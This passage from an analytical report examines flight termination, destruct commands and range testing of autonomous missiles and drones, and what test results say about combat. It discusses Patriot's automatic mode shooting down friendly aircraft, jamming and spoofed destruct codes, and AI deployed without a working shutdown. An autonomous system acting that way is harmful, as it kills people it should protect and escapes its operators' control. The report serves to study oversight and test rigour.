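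Terminating the flight with the warhead safe is worthwhile only if the warhead would otherwise have more than a 0.5/39, or about 1.3 percent, chance of hitting the town. If the warhead would explode in the crash anyway, termination over the town saves nobody. On the nearly empty range in the earlier example, termination causes an average of 10<sup>−5</sup> casualties, so an officer could justify it even if the chance of the warhead hitting the same town were only about one in four million. A false alarm over cleared ground is unlikely to hurt anyone, which is why range safety officers can follow simple rules and act early.

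The radio link is just as hard to replace. In open space and with similar antennas, a 10-watt jammer 10 km from a missile produces a signal four times as strong as a 1,000-watt command transmitter 200 km away, which is more interference than range receivers are required to reject. Militaries want autonomy partly because they expect to lose the link, so a safeguard that depends on it is likely to be unavailable when the weapon is operating most autonomously.

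A wrongful termination also does more harm in war. Suppose a defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting. A missile gets through 4 percent of the time, but this rises to 20 percent if an enemy can make one of the two interceptors destroy itself.

An autonomous flight termination system would probably transfer to combat better than command destruct, because it doesn't need a command link or a safety officer. Like a geofence, it would need new limits for each mission. It would also need position data that jamming could not corrupt and a safe place for the weapon to fall.

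### How the test article differs from the fielded weapon

Missile programs often build termination equipment only for tests. The AGM-88 HARM, an American missile that homes in on enemy radars, entered full-rate production in 1983 and went out of production in the early 2000s. Agte and colleagues report that a team still supports new telemetry and termination units for it so that the military can keep testing the missiles it has.

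A missile has little spare room, so designers commonly put the flight termination and telemetry equipment where the warhead would go. Replacing this equipment with a warhead makes the missile more dangerous and removes the means of stopping it. The fielded missile also sends back less data, so its operators may not learn that it has gone astray.

The two versions can differ in weight and balance too. Engineers can match the warhead's weight with ballast, but they still have to test the warhead and its fuze separately.

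Leaving the range equipment in place would not solve the problem, because a fielded missile with an ordinary tone receiver could accept a false command. The Range Commanders Council lists 421, 425 and 428 MHz as the frequencies US ranges commonly use for flight termination. A Global Hawk accepted a false command on one of these frequencies in 1999, and nobody can keep other users off them over enemy territory.

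Uncrewed aircraft may keep more of the equipment. If the termination system drives the control surfaces to their limits, the actuators stay on the aircraft anyway, and the program only has to decide whether to keep the receiver and its power supply. An air force might disable these for missions over enemy territory and use them on training flights at home, where it would still have a link and some control over the ground below.

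### The proposal for nuclear missiles

The longest-running argument about putting a destruct command on fielded weapons concerns nuclear missiles. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting each missile with a receiver so that the country that launched it could destroy it in flight. He had already argued for the idea in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988).

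Frankel started from the contrast with testing. A range safety officer destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the 1986 explosion, and another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile on its third test. Operational nuclear missiles had no equipment for destroying them in flight. Their main safeguards act before launch. These include permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon from working without a code but cannot help once a missile has been launched by mistake. War on the Rocks also says US nuclear command focuses on preventing unauthorized use before the president gives an order.

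Frankel also argued that the superpowers had already accepted a duty to act. Under Article 2 of their 1971 Accidents Agreement, a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accident that could lead to nuclear war must immediately make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel found no official US study of how to do this for a missile in flight.

The proposed system would have to detect the launch, inform a control center, decide whether to abort, send the destruct code and tell the threatened country. Early-warning satellites could detect a ballistic missile by the heat of its exhaust. A cruise missile gives off too little heat, so it would carry a small transmitter that would signal the launch after a delay, to avoid revealing where the missile came from.

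The destruct code would normally go through satellites. Frankel calculated the power a satellite transmitter would need as

P = 100 × 4πR²kTB / (Gσ)

The factor of 100 makes the received signal 100 times as strong as the receiver's noise, kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is a noise temperature of 300 kelvin and B is a bandwidth of 160 hertz, enough to send 50 different codes six times each. R is about 42,000 km, G is the satellite antenna's gain of 158, and σ is the effective area of the missile's antenna, about 8 square centimeters. The result is about 12 watts.

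Such a weak signal would be easy to jam. A one-watt transmitter 1,000 km from the missile would match its strength. But jamming is a smaller problem here than in most combat, because the country in the missile's path would want the destruct code to get through. The more serious danger is that an enemy could send a destruct code of its own.

### Finding a safe way to destroy a warhead

A ballistic missile travels through space for part of its flight, so it has something like a cleared range below it. It would be easiest to destroy while its engines were burning, with the explosives that test missiles already carry. However, Frankel thought the engines could burn out before anyone had detected the launch, established that it was unauthorized and sent the code. The system would therefore also need to destroy the warheads later, high above the Earth.

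Disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the threatened country could not tell that it had been disarmed and might retaliate. Frankel considered a conventional explosion, which radar could detect but a dishonest attacker might fake. The alternative was to set off the warhead at very low yield, so that X-ray detectors could confirm its destruction.

This second method conflicts with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions in outer space, including those that are not tests. The two governments would have needed to agree on an exception, and satellite operators would have had reason to object. Proof of destruction is therefore harder to provide than the 12-watt transmitter.

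Cruise missiles offer a better safe state. Frankel suggested that a coded message could disarm the missile, turn it toward an ocean or the North Pole, and make it climb so that others could see it. This would resemble a return-home routine more than flight termination. It would work only if the guidance computer still carried out commands, so it might suit an unauthorized launch of a working missile but not a guidance failure.

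### Stolen codes and false commands

The military had rejected the idea long before Frankel's article. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Thomas Power, who led the US Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, as warning that people with inside knowledge could use a recall or self-destruct mechanism to turn the weapons into duds. It also quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who explains that the command refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to set them all off in flight.

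Frankel's first reply was that an enemy could not guess the code. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values. If each missile accepted no more than 100 attempts, an enemy trying to destroy 1,000 missiles would have about a one-in-43,000 chance of destroying even one.

An enemy might instead intercept a new code as the missile and the control center exchanged it. Frankel proposed protecting the code with a one-time pad, a random key that both ends hold and use only once. Suppose the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The sender writes 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ, which gives 010011. The control center compares that with the key in the same way and recovers 011010. Someone who intercepts 010011 without the key learns nothing about the code.

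The remaining risk is theft by an insider. Frankel suggested storing the codes in several places and splitting each code so that no single center held all of it. He acknowledged that no arrangement could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk.

Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver. The receivers would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided to attack, the control center would send the second code, making stolen destruct codes useless.

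The disable code answers much of Power's objection, but it must be kept secret because someone who stole it could make an unauthorized launch impossible to stop. For this reason, Frankel proposed keeping the disable codes at a higher level of command than the launch codes. The code must also reach every missile, possibly during a nuclear attack. Sending it before the launch order would help, but only if leaders had already ruled out changing their minds.

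### Confidence in the deterrent

Even a system that no enemy could break into might malfunction. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were very uncomfortable with it, mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links even more, because these could stop a commander from firing at all.

This objection is much stronger for a flaw shared by every missile than for random failures. If one receiver in 1,000 destroyed its missile by mistake, a force of 400 missiles would lose an average of 0.4, probably fewer than it would lose to ordinary faults. But if one design error or stolen set of codes could disable the whole force, leaders might doubt their deterrent even if such a failure were very unlikely, and an enemy might hope to exploit the weakness.

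Frankel also thought a destruct command would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check a warning of attack, because they could launch some missiles and destroy them if the warning proved false. He argued that this would make a threat to launch on warning more believable, and so a better deterrent.

Using a safety device this way is dangerous because the other side would see missiles coming and could not know that anyone meant to destroy them. It might fire back before the 20 minutes were over. Frankel noted the related concern that a president might use the system to "play chicken", but considered this unrealistic given the previous 40 years.

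Taking missiles off high alert is another, simpler way to reduce the danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argued that keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes makes accidental, unauthorized or mistaken launches more likely. Taking them off high alert would give people more time before launch and would not require a receiver that an enemy could attack. It would not stop a missile after launch, so the strongest case for Frankel's system is as a backup for unauthorized launches in peacetime, when communications work and the deterrent is not in use.

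### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile without a live warhead into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said that the missile, flying at about 40,000 feet, initially took another course, then turned toward Pakistan and traveled 124 km inside the country before crashing near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged property but killed nobody.

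India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That August, the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. In a later court case, it said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in.

The accident supports Frankel's premise that a country with nuclear weapons can launch a missile by mistake. It also makes part of the solution look feasible. The flight lasted a little under seven minutes, including about three before the missile entered Pakistan, so someone would have had far longer to act than the few seconds a range safety officer usually has. At 40,000 feet, the missile would have been within line of sight of a ground transmitter up to about 450 km away, so one near the launch site could probably have reached it without a satellite.

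Three minutes would have been enough only if the crew had reported the launch immediately and someone nearby had the authority to destroy the missile. At 900 m/s, the missile would have flown 54 km closer to the border during each minute spent looking for a senior officer.

The main benefit of destroying the missile over India would have been keeping an unexplained weapon out of nuclear-armed Pakistan. During the flight, Pakistan could not be sure that the missile was unarmed or that no others would follow. Destroying it would not necessarily have reduced the danger to people on the ground, since the wreckage could have hit someone in India instead.

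Pakistan's foreign ministry asked afterward whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. India has not given a detailed public answer. The ministry also asked why India had not told Pakistan about the launch immediately. Frankel's plan included telling the threatened country at once, which India could have done without adding anything to the missile.

The BrahMos case is weaker evidence for putting destruct receivers on nuclear missiles. The missile was conventional, so a stolen destruct code would not have threatened India's nuclear deterrent. Disconnecting the missile during maintenance would also have prevented the launch, at less cost than fitting a receiver to stop the flight. A destruct command is most useful against failures that such precautions miss, and one accident is not enough to tell how common those are.

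### Weapons that already make themselves safe

Some fielded weapons destroy or disarm themselves. The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, explodes about 17 seconds after launch if it has not hit anything. The land-based version of the Phalanx gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, fires rounds that explode at the end of their flight so that they do not land intact among the people the gun is protecting.

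Self-destruction works for a weapon that has missed its target because the weapon can no longer complete its mission. A timer or similar device can trigger self-destruction without a radio link, so an enemy cannot set it off with a false command. The fragments can still hurt people, but they are usually less dangerous than a live warhead falling intact.

Rules requiring safeguards on weapons used in combat are older than guided missiles. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 prohibits torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. It also prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A mine that meets this rule works like a test vehicle with a link fail-safe, except that it disarms itself and may take up to an hour instead of seconds.

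Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1996 treaty on mines, limits how often safeguards may fail in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the full 10 percent fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in no more than one in 100 of those. The combined limit matches the 0.999 reliability that ranges require of termination systems, although these may have only seconds to make a missile safe, rather than the months allowed for a mine.

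Other weapons let an operator call off an attack. The Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, sends video to its operator, who can abort the attack shortly before impact. Israel's larger Harop can also break off an attack and resume circling.

An operator can wave off an attack only if the link is working and there is enough time. If the munition dives at 45 m/s, and the video delay and the operator's decision together take 3.5 seconds, the operator must recognize the mistake at least 160 m from the target, plus the distance the munition needs to pull up. After a wave-off, the munition is still armed and in the air with a limited battery, so the operator has to find another target or a safe place to bring it down.

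### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a flight termination system in combat. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within those limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

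Ending an engagement means not attacking, while flight termination brings the vehicle down. An uncrewed fighter can end an engagement by flying home, but a missile cannot land, so its designers have to decide separately what happens to the missile and its warhead.

Suppose a loitering munition has 30 minutes to find an armored vehicle inside a square 20 km on each side. Near the end of that time, it has found nothing, and jamming prevents it from contacting its operator. Under the directive, it must not attack after the deadline. It could make its warhead safe and fly to a spot that planners believe is empty. If that spot is 15 km away and the munition flies at 30 m/s, the trip takes more than eight minutes. Unless the battery lasts well beyond 30 minutes, the munition has to stop searching after about 21 minutes.

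This choice depends on the munition having an accurate position. If an enemy has corrupted its navigation, it may wrongly calculate that it is still inside the square and continue. The directive does not require separate equipment to check the munition's position, so the software that selects the target may also determine whether the munition is within its limits.

The directive requires tests to show that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures, conditions that ranges do not normally reproduce in full. Designers must include appropriate protection against tampering and clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

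None of these requirements has a numerical threshold like the 0.999 for termination systems. The directive assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy, but does not set them. The officials who review each weapon therefore largely decide how much testing gives "sufficient confidence".

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this review. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both stay within limits, so calling an aircraft like the YFQ-44A semi-autonomous changes who must approve it, but it must still end an engagement that exceeds its limits.

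Outsiders can rarely check how a particular weapon meets that duty. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive dates from November 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last been revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

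The deadline was September 3. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the policy.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. These requirements can conflict when a fielded weapon has to be stopped. A destruct receiver could satisfy both if only the military held its keys, but a manufacturer's means of shutting down its weapons remotely would conflict with the second.

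The order also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could weaken safeguards, including the requirement that weapons "allow for termination". He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming people in an allied country so that the ally would restrict US bases or flights. An adversary with that aim could make the weapon fail over a town instead of destroying it, and even a working termination system might hurt people there.

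Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive already uses that phrase. A law would make it harder to drop the requirement in a later revision of the directive, but it would not by itself give a commander a way to stop a missile after launch.

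## Judging what range results say about behavior in combat

Most missiles and many drones fly in combat without a flight termination system, so their users depend on the autonomy to behave well. Much of the evidence that it will comes from test ranges. A successful test program may support the claims that the tests harmed nobody, that the autonomy behaved well on the range, and that it will behave well in combat, but range safety establishes only the first of these.

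A drone that lost control on every flight could still meet the Range Commanders Council's casualty criteria if it stayed over cleared ground. To show that the autonomy behaved well, a program needs records of what the autonomy did and how often a person or another system had to intervene. Predicting its behavior in war also requires evidence that those records apply to conditions partly chosen by an enemy.

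### The casualty example without a termination system

In the earlier casualty example, fitting a termination system to an uncrewed jet cut expected casualties from 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> per flight hour. If the fielded version lacks that system, the figure returns to 10<sup>−5</sup>, even though the software is the same.

Combat can raise it much further. The table uses the town and the warhead from the previous section.

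| Situation | Expected casualties per flight hour |
|---|---:|
| Countryside, with a termination system | 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Countryside, without one | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Town, without one, warhead does not explode | 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Town, without one, warhead explodes | 4 × 10<sup>−2</sup> |

The last figure is about four million times the first. Range safety figures mostly reflect the termination system and the empty ground, so they are weak evidence that a weapon is trustworthy.

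Even the last row omits a serious kind of error, because the calculation counts only people hit by an aircraft that falls out of control. An aircraft that flies perfectly but attacks a bus it has misidentified as a military truck does not add to the crash rate. On a range, with an inert warhead and an empty bus, the same error would hurt nobody.

### What thirty clean flights show

The method used earlier to count the trials a termination system would need also works in reverse. It gives the highest failure rate p that n clean flights of the autonomy still allow at 95 percent confidence:

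p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If a weapon completes 30 test flights without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The termination system on the same aircraft has to meet a standard of 0.1 percent. Pilots never had to take over from the AI in 21 test flights of the X-62A, but that result would still allow a failure rate of up to 13 percent, even if every flight had used the same software.

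The calculation also assumes that future flights resemble the past ones. Suppose that 20 percent of the conditions a drone will meet in combat never came up in testing, perhaps because the range could not reproduce a certain kind of jamming. Nothing in the record rules out failure on every flight in those conditions. The worst-case bound is then

0.8 × 9.5% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 28%

More flights of the same kind barely help.

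| Flights without a failure | Bound for tested conditions | Worst-case bound if 20% of conditions are untested |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 22% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 21% |

The bound cannot fall below 20 percent until the program tests the missing conditions. A single flight under the missing kind of jamming may therefore be worth more than the next 270 flights without it.

The 28 percent is an upper limit on the failure rate, and the actual rate could be lower. If engineers had good reason to believe that the drone would fail no more than 30 percent of the time in the untested conditions, the limit would drop to about 14 percent. But they would need evidence other than the 30 flights, such as an analysis of how the drone navigates when it loses satellite signals.

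Opinion pollsters avoid this problem by sampling at random from the whole population, but a test team has no list of future combat conditions to sample from, and an enemy will try to change how often each condition occurs. If the enemy discovers the weakness and creates the untested conditions on half of all flights, the worst-case bound rises to 55 percent.

Software updates also reduce the number of flights that count as evidence about the current version. If a program makes 30 flights without a failure, split evenly across three versions, only ten of those flights tested the latest version, and ten flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. Engineers can argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies after a small change, but retraining weakens that argument.

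### Records that end too early

When a range safety officer terminates a flight, nobody finds out what the vehicle would have done next. It might have turned back a second later or flown on to the nearest town.

How a program counts terminated flights can greatly change its estimated failure rate. Suppose the range terminated 2 of 30 flights near a boundary, and the other 28 went well. If both terminations count as failures, the failure rate could be as high as 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the program leaves them out as "incomplete", that upper bound falls to 10 percent.

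Statisticians have methods for incomplete records, such as those of patients who move away during a medical trial. The usual methods assume that the reason a record stops is unrelated to what would have happened afterward. Termination violates this assumption because the officer ends the test when the vehicle is doing something alarming.

A watchdog ends the record of the autonomy's own behavior even earlier. If it always turns a jet back 5 km from the edge of the range, the team never learns whether the autonomy would have turned at 4 km. Minimum distances between aircraft likewise keep the team from seeing what the autonomy does when a collision is close. A digital target can maneuver and hide only in the ways its programmers included.

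The difference between range and combat may matter most when a drone loses its radio link. On a range, a fail-safe may then end the flight within seconds. Over Kyiv in December 2026, Russian drones that had lost their way kept flying. Ukrainian jamming was forcing them to choose targets with their on-board systems, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). He said the jamming could not bring the drones down or redirect them, and that they struck wherever they happened to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). This explanation comes from the side under attack, not from the drones' designers. Still, a range test of a similar drone with a link fail-safe would end at about the point where the danger to the city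 began.

After a flight is terminated, a test team can use simulation to partly reconstruct what would have happened next. The team saves the vehicle's state and sensor data at the moment of termination, then runs the same software from that point in a simulator many times, with slightly different winds and sensor errors. If the simulated aircraft turns back in 95 runs out of 100, the termination was probably unnecessary. The method works poorly if the problem came from a hardware fault that the simulator does not model.

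The range can also let flights run longer. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organization, recommends broadening test safety policies because uncrewed systems do not put lives at risk in the same way as crewed ones. A range could accept losing more drones over a large empty area to see what they do after something goes wrong. It would still need a termination limit around every protected area, so testers would still see little of the most dangerous behavior.

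### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defense system that can fire automatically at aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But two of the 11 engagements were of friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

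The Board described Patriot's software, displays and procedures as a "poor match" to the conditions in Iraq. They suited heavy missile attacks, in which crews would have little time and most objects on the screen would be hostile. But the nine missiles came during a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

This change in proportions can make a good test result misleading. Suppose an air defense system recognizes friendly aircraft correctly 99.9 percent of the time. In a range test with 50 friendly aircraft, it has a 95 percent chance of making no mistakes. Over 41,000 sorties, classifying each aircraft once, it would make about 41 mistakes. Even if it also detected all nine missiles, more than four out of five of its alarms would be false.

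Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which was still too many. A range would need roughly 60,000 friendly passes without an error to demonstrate, at 95 percent confidence, an error rate no higher than that.

Rarity explains only part of the failure, because earlier tests had found the main weakness. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that said too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, said that joint tests had revealed related communications problems as far back as the early 1990s. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the Army and the other services had never found the resolve to fix the identification system.

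Patriot's automatic mode had a similar history. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, who spent more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working with air defense systems, traces the mode's engagement logic to Safeguard. That system was designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to confuse with targets. Studies before Patriot entered service in 1984 found the logic too "brittle" for ordinary air defense, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army's initial guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

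Patriot used its automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley argues that the apparent success made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. A good combat record, like a good range record, can mislead if the next war is different.

The loss of the F-18 involved a procedure only days old. After the Tornado incident, commanders had crews keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radio interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

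No test before the war could have covered this exact combination, because the procedure did not exist yet. Patriot also let an operator abort the interceptor in flight, a safeguard that most fielded missiles lack. Such a safeguard protects no one if its operators believe the missile is going where it should. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor. Hawley considered that unfair, since the board knew how the engagement had ended and the officer did not.

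### Drones in trials and in Ukraine

The HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, uses AI to find targets. Once the pilot confirms a target, the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. Helsing (2026) said the drone had hit all or nearly all of its targets in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. According to Kyiv Post, the company was confident that this performance would "translate well" to the battlefield, even under jamming.

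A Ukrainian document sent to the German defense ministry gave a much lower figure of five hits in 14 attempts, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarizes reporting by the German newspaper of that name. The summary attributes the misses mostly to the drone itself, including unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and inflexible touch controls. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* instead reports that the document blamed Russian jamming. Both explanations may be partly right, since jamming can make a video link unstable.

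Helsing disputes much of the criticism. The company denied a high failure rate on takeoff and said it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, describes a later attempt that its reporters watched near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. The crew had chosen the day for its good weather forecast. The motor failed to start at first because the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. After takeoff, clouds made navigation difficult and the crew aborted the mission. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. A range could have tested for both the connection problem and the clouds, since neither required an enemy. The commander also said that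 the AI cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed, a weakness that would not show up in a trial where every target is intact.

The next results were much better. American and British troops tested the HX-2 under active jamming during the Project Flytrap exercise in Lithuania in April and May 2026, and it hit 15 of 17 targets, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. A US reconnaissance drone could not work effectively in the same jamming, so the troops also used the HX-2 to search for targets, according to InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026).

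Both samples are small. At 95 percent confidence, five hits in 14 attempts are consistent with a true hit rate from 13 to 65 percent, and 15 in 17 with a rate from 64 to 99 percent. Even so, if the drone had the same hit rate in both places, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

So something other than luck probably changed, but the numbers don't show what. Helsing says it substantially upgraded the drone using combat experience. Compared with the front, the targets in Lithuania may also have been easier or the jamming weaker. To separate these explanations, someone would have to fly both versions against the same targets in the same jamming.

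Other evidence since then is favorable but indirect. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that demand for a version called the HX-2 LT was growing among Ukrainian units by October. Soldiers near the front have good reason to want drones that work, but they may also order an imperfect drone because they have nothing better. In November, two German attack drones passed live-fire trials, a step toward first deliveries planned by the end of the year (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*).

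Other drones have had problems in combat like the HX-2's. The American company Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022, where Russian jamming hampered them, according to DroneXL (2025). Eight Ukrainian companies said in the winter of 2025–26 that their interceptor drones were ready, but speed alone was not enough to catch Russia's jet-powered drones in combat (Mukhina, 2026). Speed is easy to measure on a range, which may be one reason it received so much attention.

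These cases probably overstate how often test results fail to carry over to combat, because reporters have more reason to investigate a drone that disappoints. Bad results on a range can also mislead. Anduril's Altius drones crashed twice in tests in November 2025, once in an 8,000-foot nosedive, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The company told The Defense Post that these were isolated examples among hundreds of tests and that it deliberately pushes prototypes to their limits. A team that does so should expect some crashes, and a record without crashes may only mean that the tests were easy, so readers need to know what the team was trying to do before they can interpret either result.

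### Making tests more like combat

The most direct remedy is to test against people who are trying to make the weapon fail. The AARGM-ER, a new US Navy missile that homes in on enemy radars, succeeded in only one of three tests against simulated air defenses in fiscal year 2025, according to Flight International.

Ranges cannot reproduce combat conditions for every weapon and threat. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's test office said in January 2025 that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and electronic warfare. Powerful jamming can also disrupt civilian users outside the range. A mock enemy can copy only the jammers and tactics that testers know about, and a real enemy may change its jammers and tactics within weeks.

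Simulation can cover more conditions than live testing. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the realistic testing of US weapons, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". The office wants testers to keep using rigorous statistics to check simulations against physical tests.

Agreement with physical tests validates a simulation only for the conditions of those tests. Suppose a drone completes 100,000 simulated flights without a failure, which limits its failure rate in the simulator to about 0.003 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that the simulator omits a form of jamming that would defeat the drone on one real flight in five, that possibility alone adds 1 percentage point to the expected failure rate, more than 300 times the limit from the simulated flights. Beyond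 a certain point, the program would learn more from one physical test of an uncertain part of the simulator than from another million simulated flights.

Staged fielding means issuing a weapon first for limited uses, such as attacks on vehicles in areas without civilians, and expanding its use as evidence builds up. Experience with Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, suggests that this can work. A Ukrainian sergeant told DW that the drone did badly at first but, after the company responded to feedback, went on to hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk.

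The early stages of such a process expose real people to a weapon that still has faults. A drone that disappears behind enemy lines may leave no data on why it failed. Each wider use also brings conditions that the previous stage did not test. A weapon can even enter service before full testing. DOT&E does not expect the AARGM-ER's full operational test until after the missile's planned entry into service in fiscal year 2027.

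The easiest way to keep safety interventions from hiding the autonomy's failures is to record every intervention. Suppose a program completes 30 flights without hurting anyone, but the watchdog takes over on four of them, a safety pilot takes over on one, and the range terminates another. "Thirty safe flights" accurately describes range safety, but it omits that the autonomy needed help on six flights, and a fielded weapon may not get that help.

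For each intervention, the log should include the autonomy software's sensor data and commands, the limit the weapon was approaching, and a simulation of what would have happened without the intervention. Engineers can then separate necessary interventions from premature ones. The log will still miss errors that don't trigger an intervention. If a drone picks the wrong vehicle in the middle of the range, it won't trigger a geofence, so someone has to compare its target choices with the correct ones after every flight.

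### The Pentagon's manual on testing AI

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires several of these remedies. It covers operational testing, which examines whether a weapon works in realistic use, and live-fire testing, which examines how well it survives attack and how lethal it is.

The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train an AI model on the first, tune it with the second, and share the third with testers to measure what the finished model can do. Testers keep the fourth, independent set secret because a developer who can see the test data may, even unintentionally, choose the version of the model that happens to do best on them. The independent set must include examples unlike the training data, and testers are to expand it over time.

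This partly addresses the problem of untested conditions. A program must show how its model handles some surprises, but people on the same side still devise those surprises, using existing scenarios and whatever data they can collect or create.

Testers must also do the following:

- test resistance to attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupted training data or inputs designed to deceive it
- combine live and simulated testing to explore failures safely
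- document unexpected behavior, both in tests and in operational use
- examine whether users can recognize and react to such behavior
- support monitoring after fielding, including ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version

The requirement to examine users is relevant to the Patriot case, where crews had learned to trust the automation. The monitoring requirement is the closest equivalent in the field to a range safeguard, although returning to an earlier software version would not affect a missile already in flight.

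The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as target recognition software often does. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to teach software to fly and fight, so the manual may cover the part of a drone that recognizes a tank but not the part that decides how to attack it. The department planned to extend the manual to reinforcement learning and generative AI when test procedures for them matured.

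It also leaves test organizations to define what counts as adequate testing. They might, for example, measure how closely the test data match the expected operating environment, but a program cannot look up how many flights it needs. DOT&E's annual report says the office will "reexamine and overhaul" its policies and manuals, so these requirements may change.

### Fewer people to check the results

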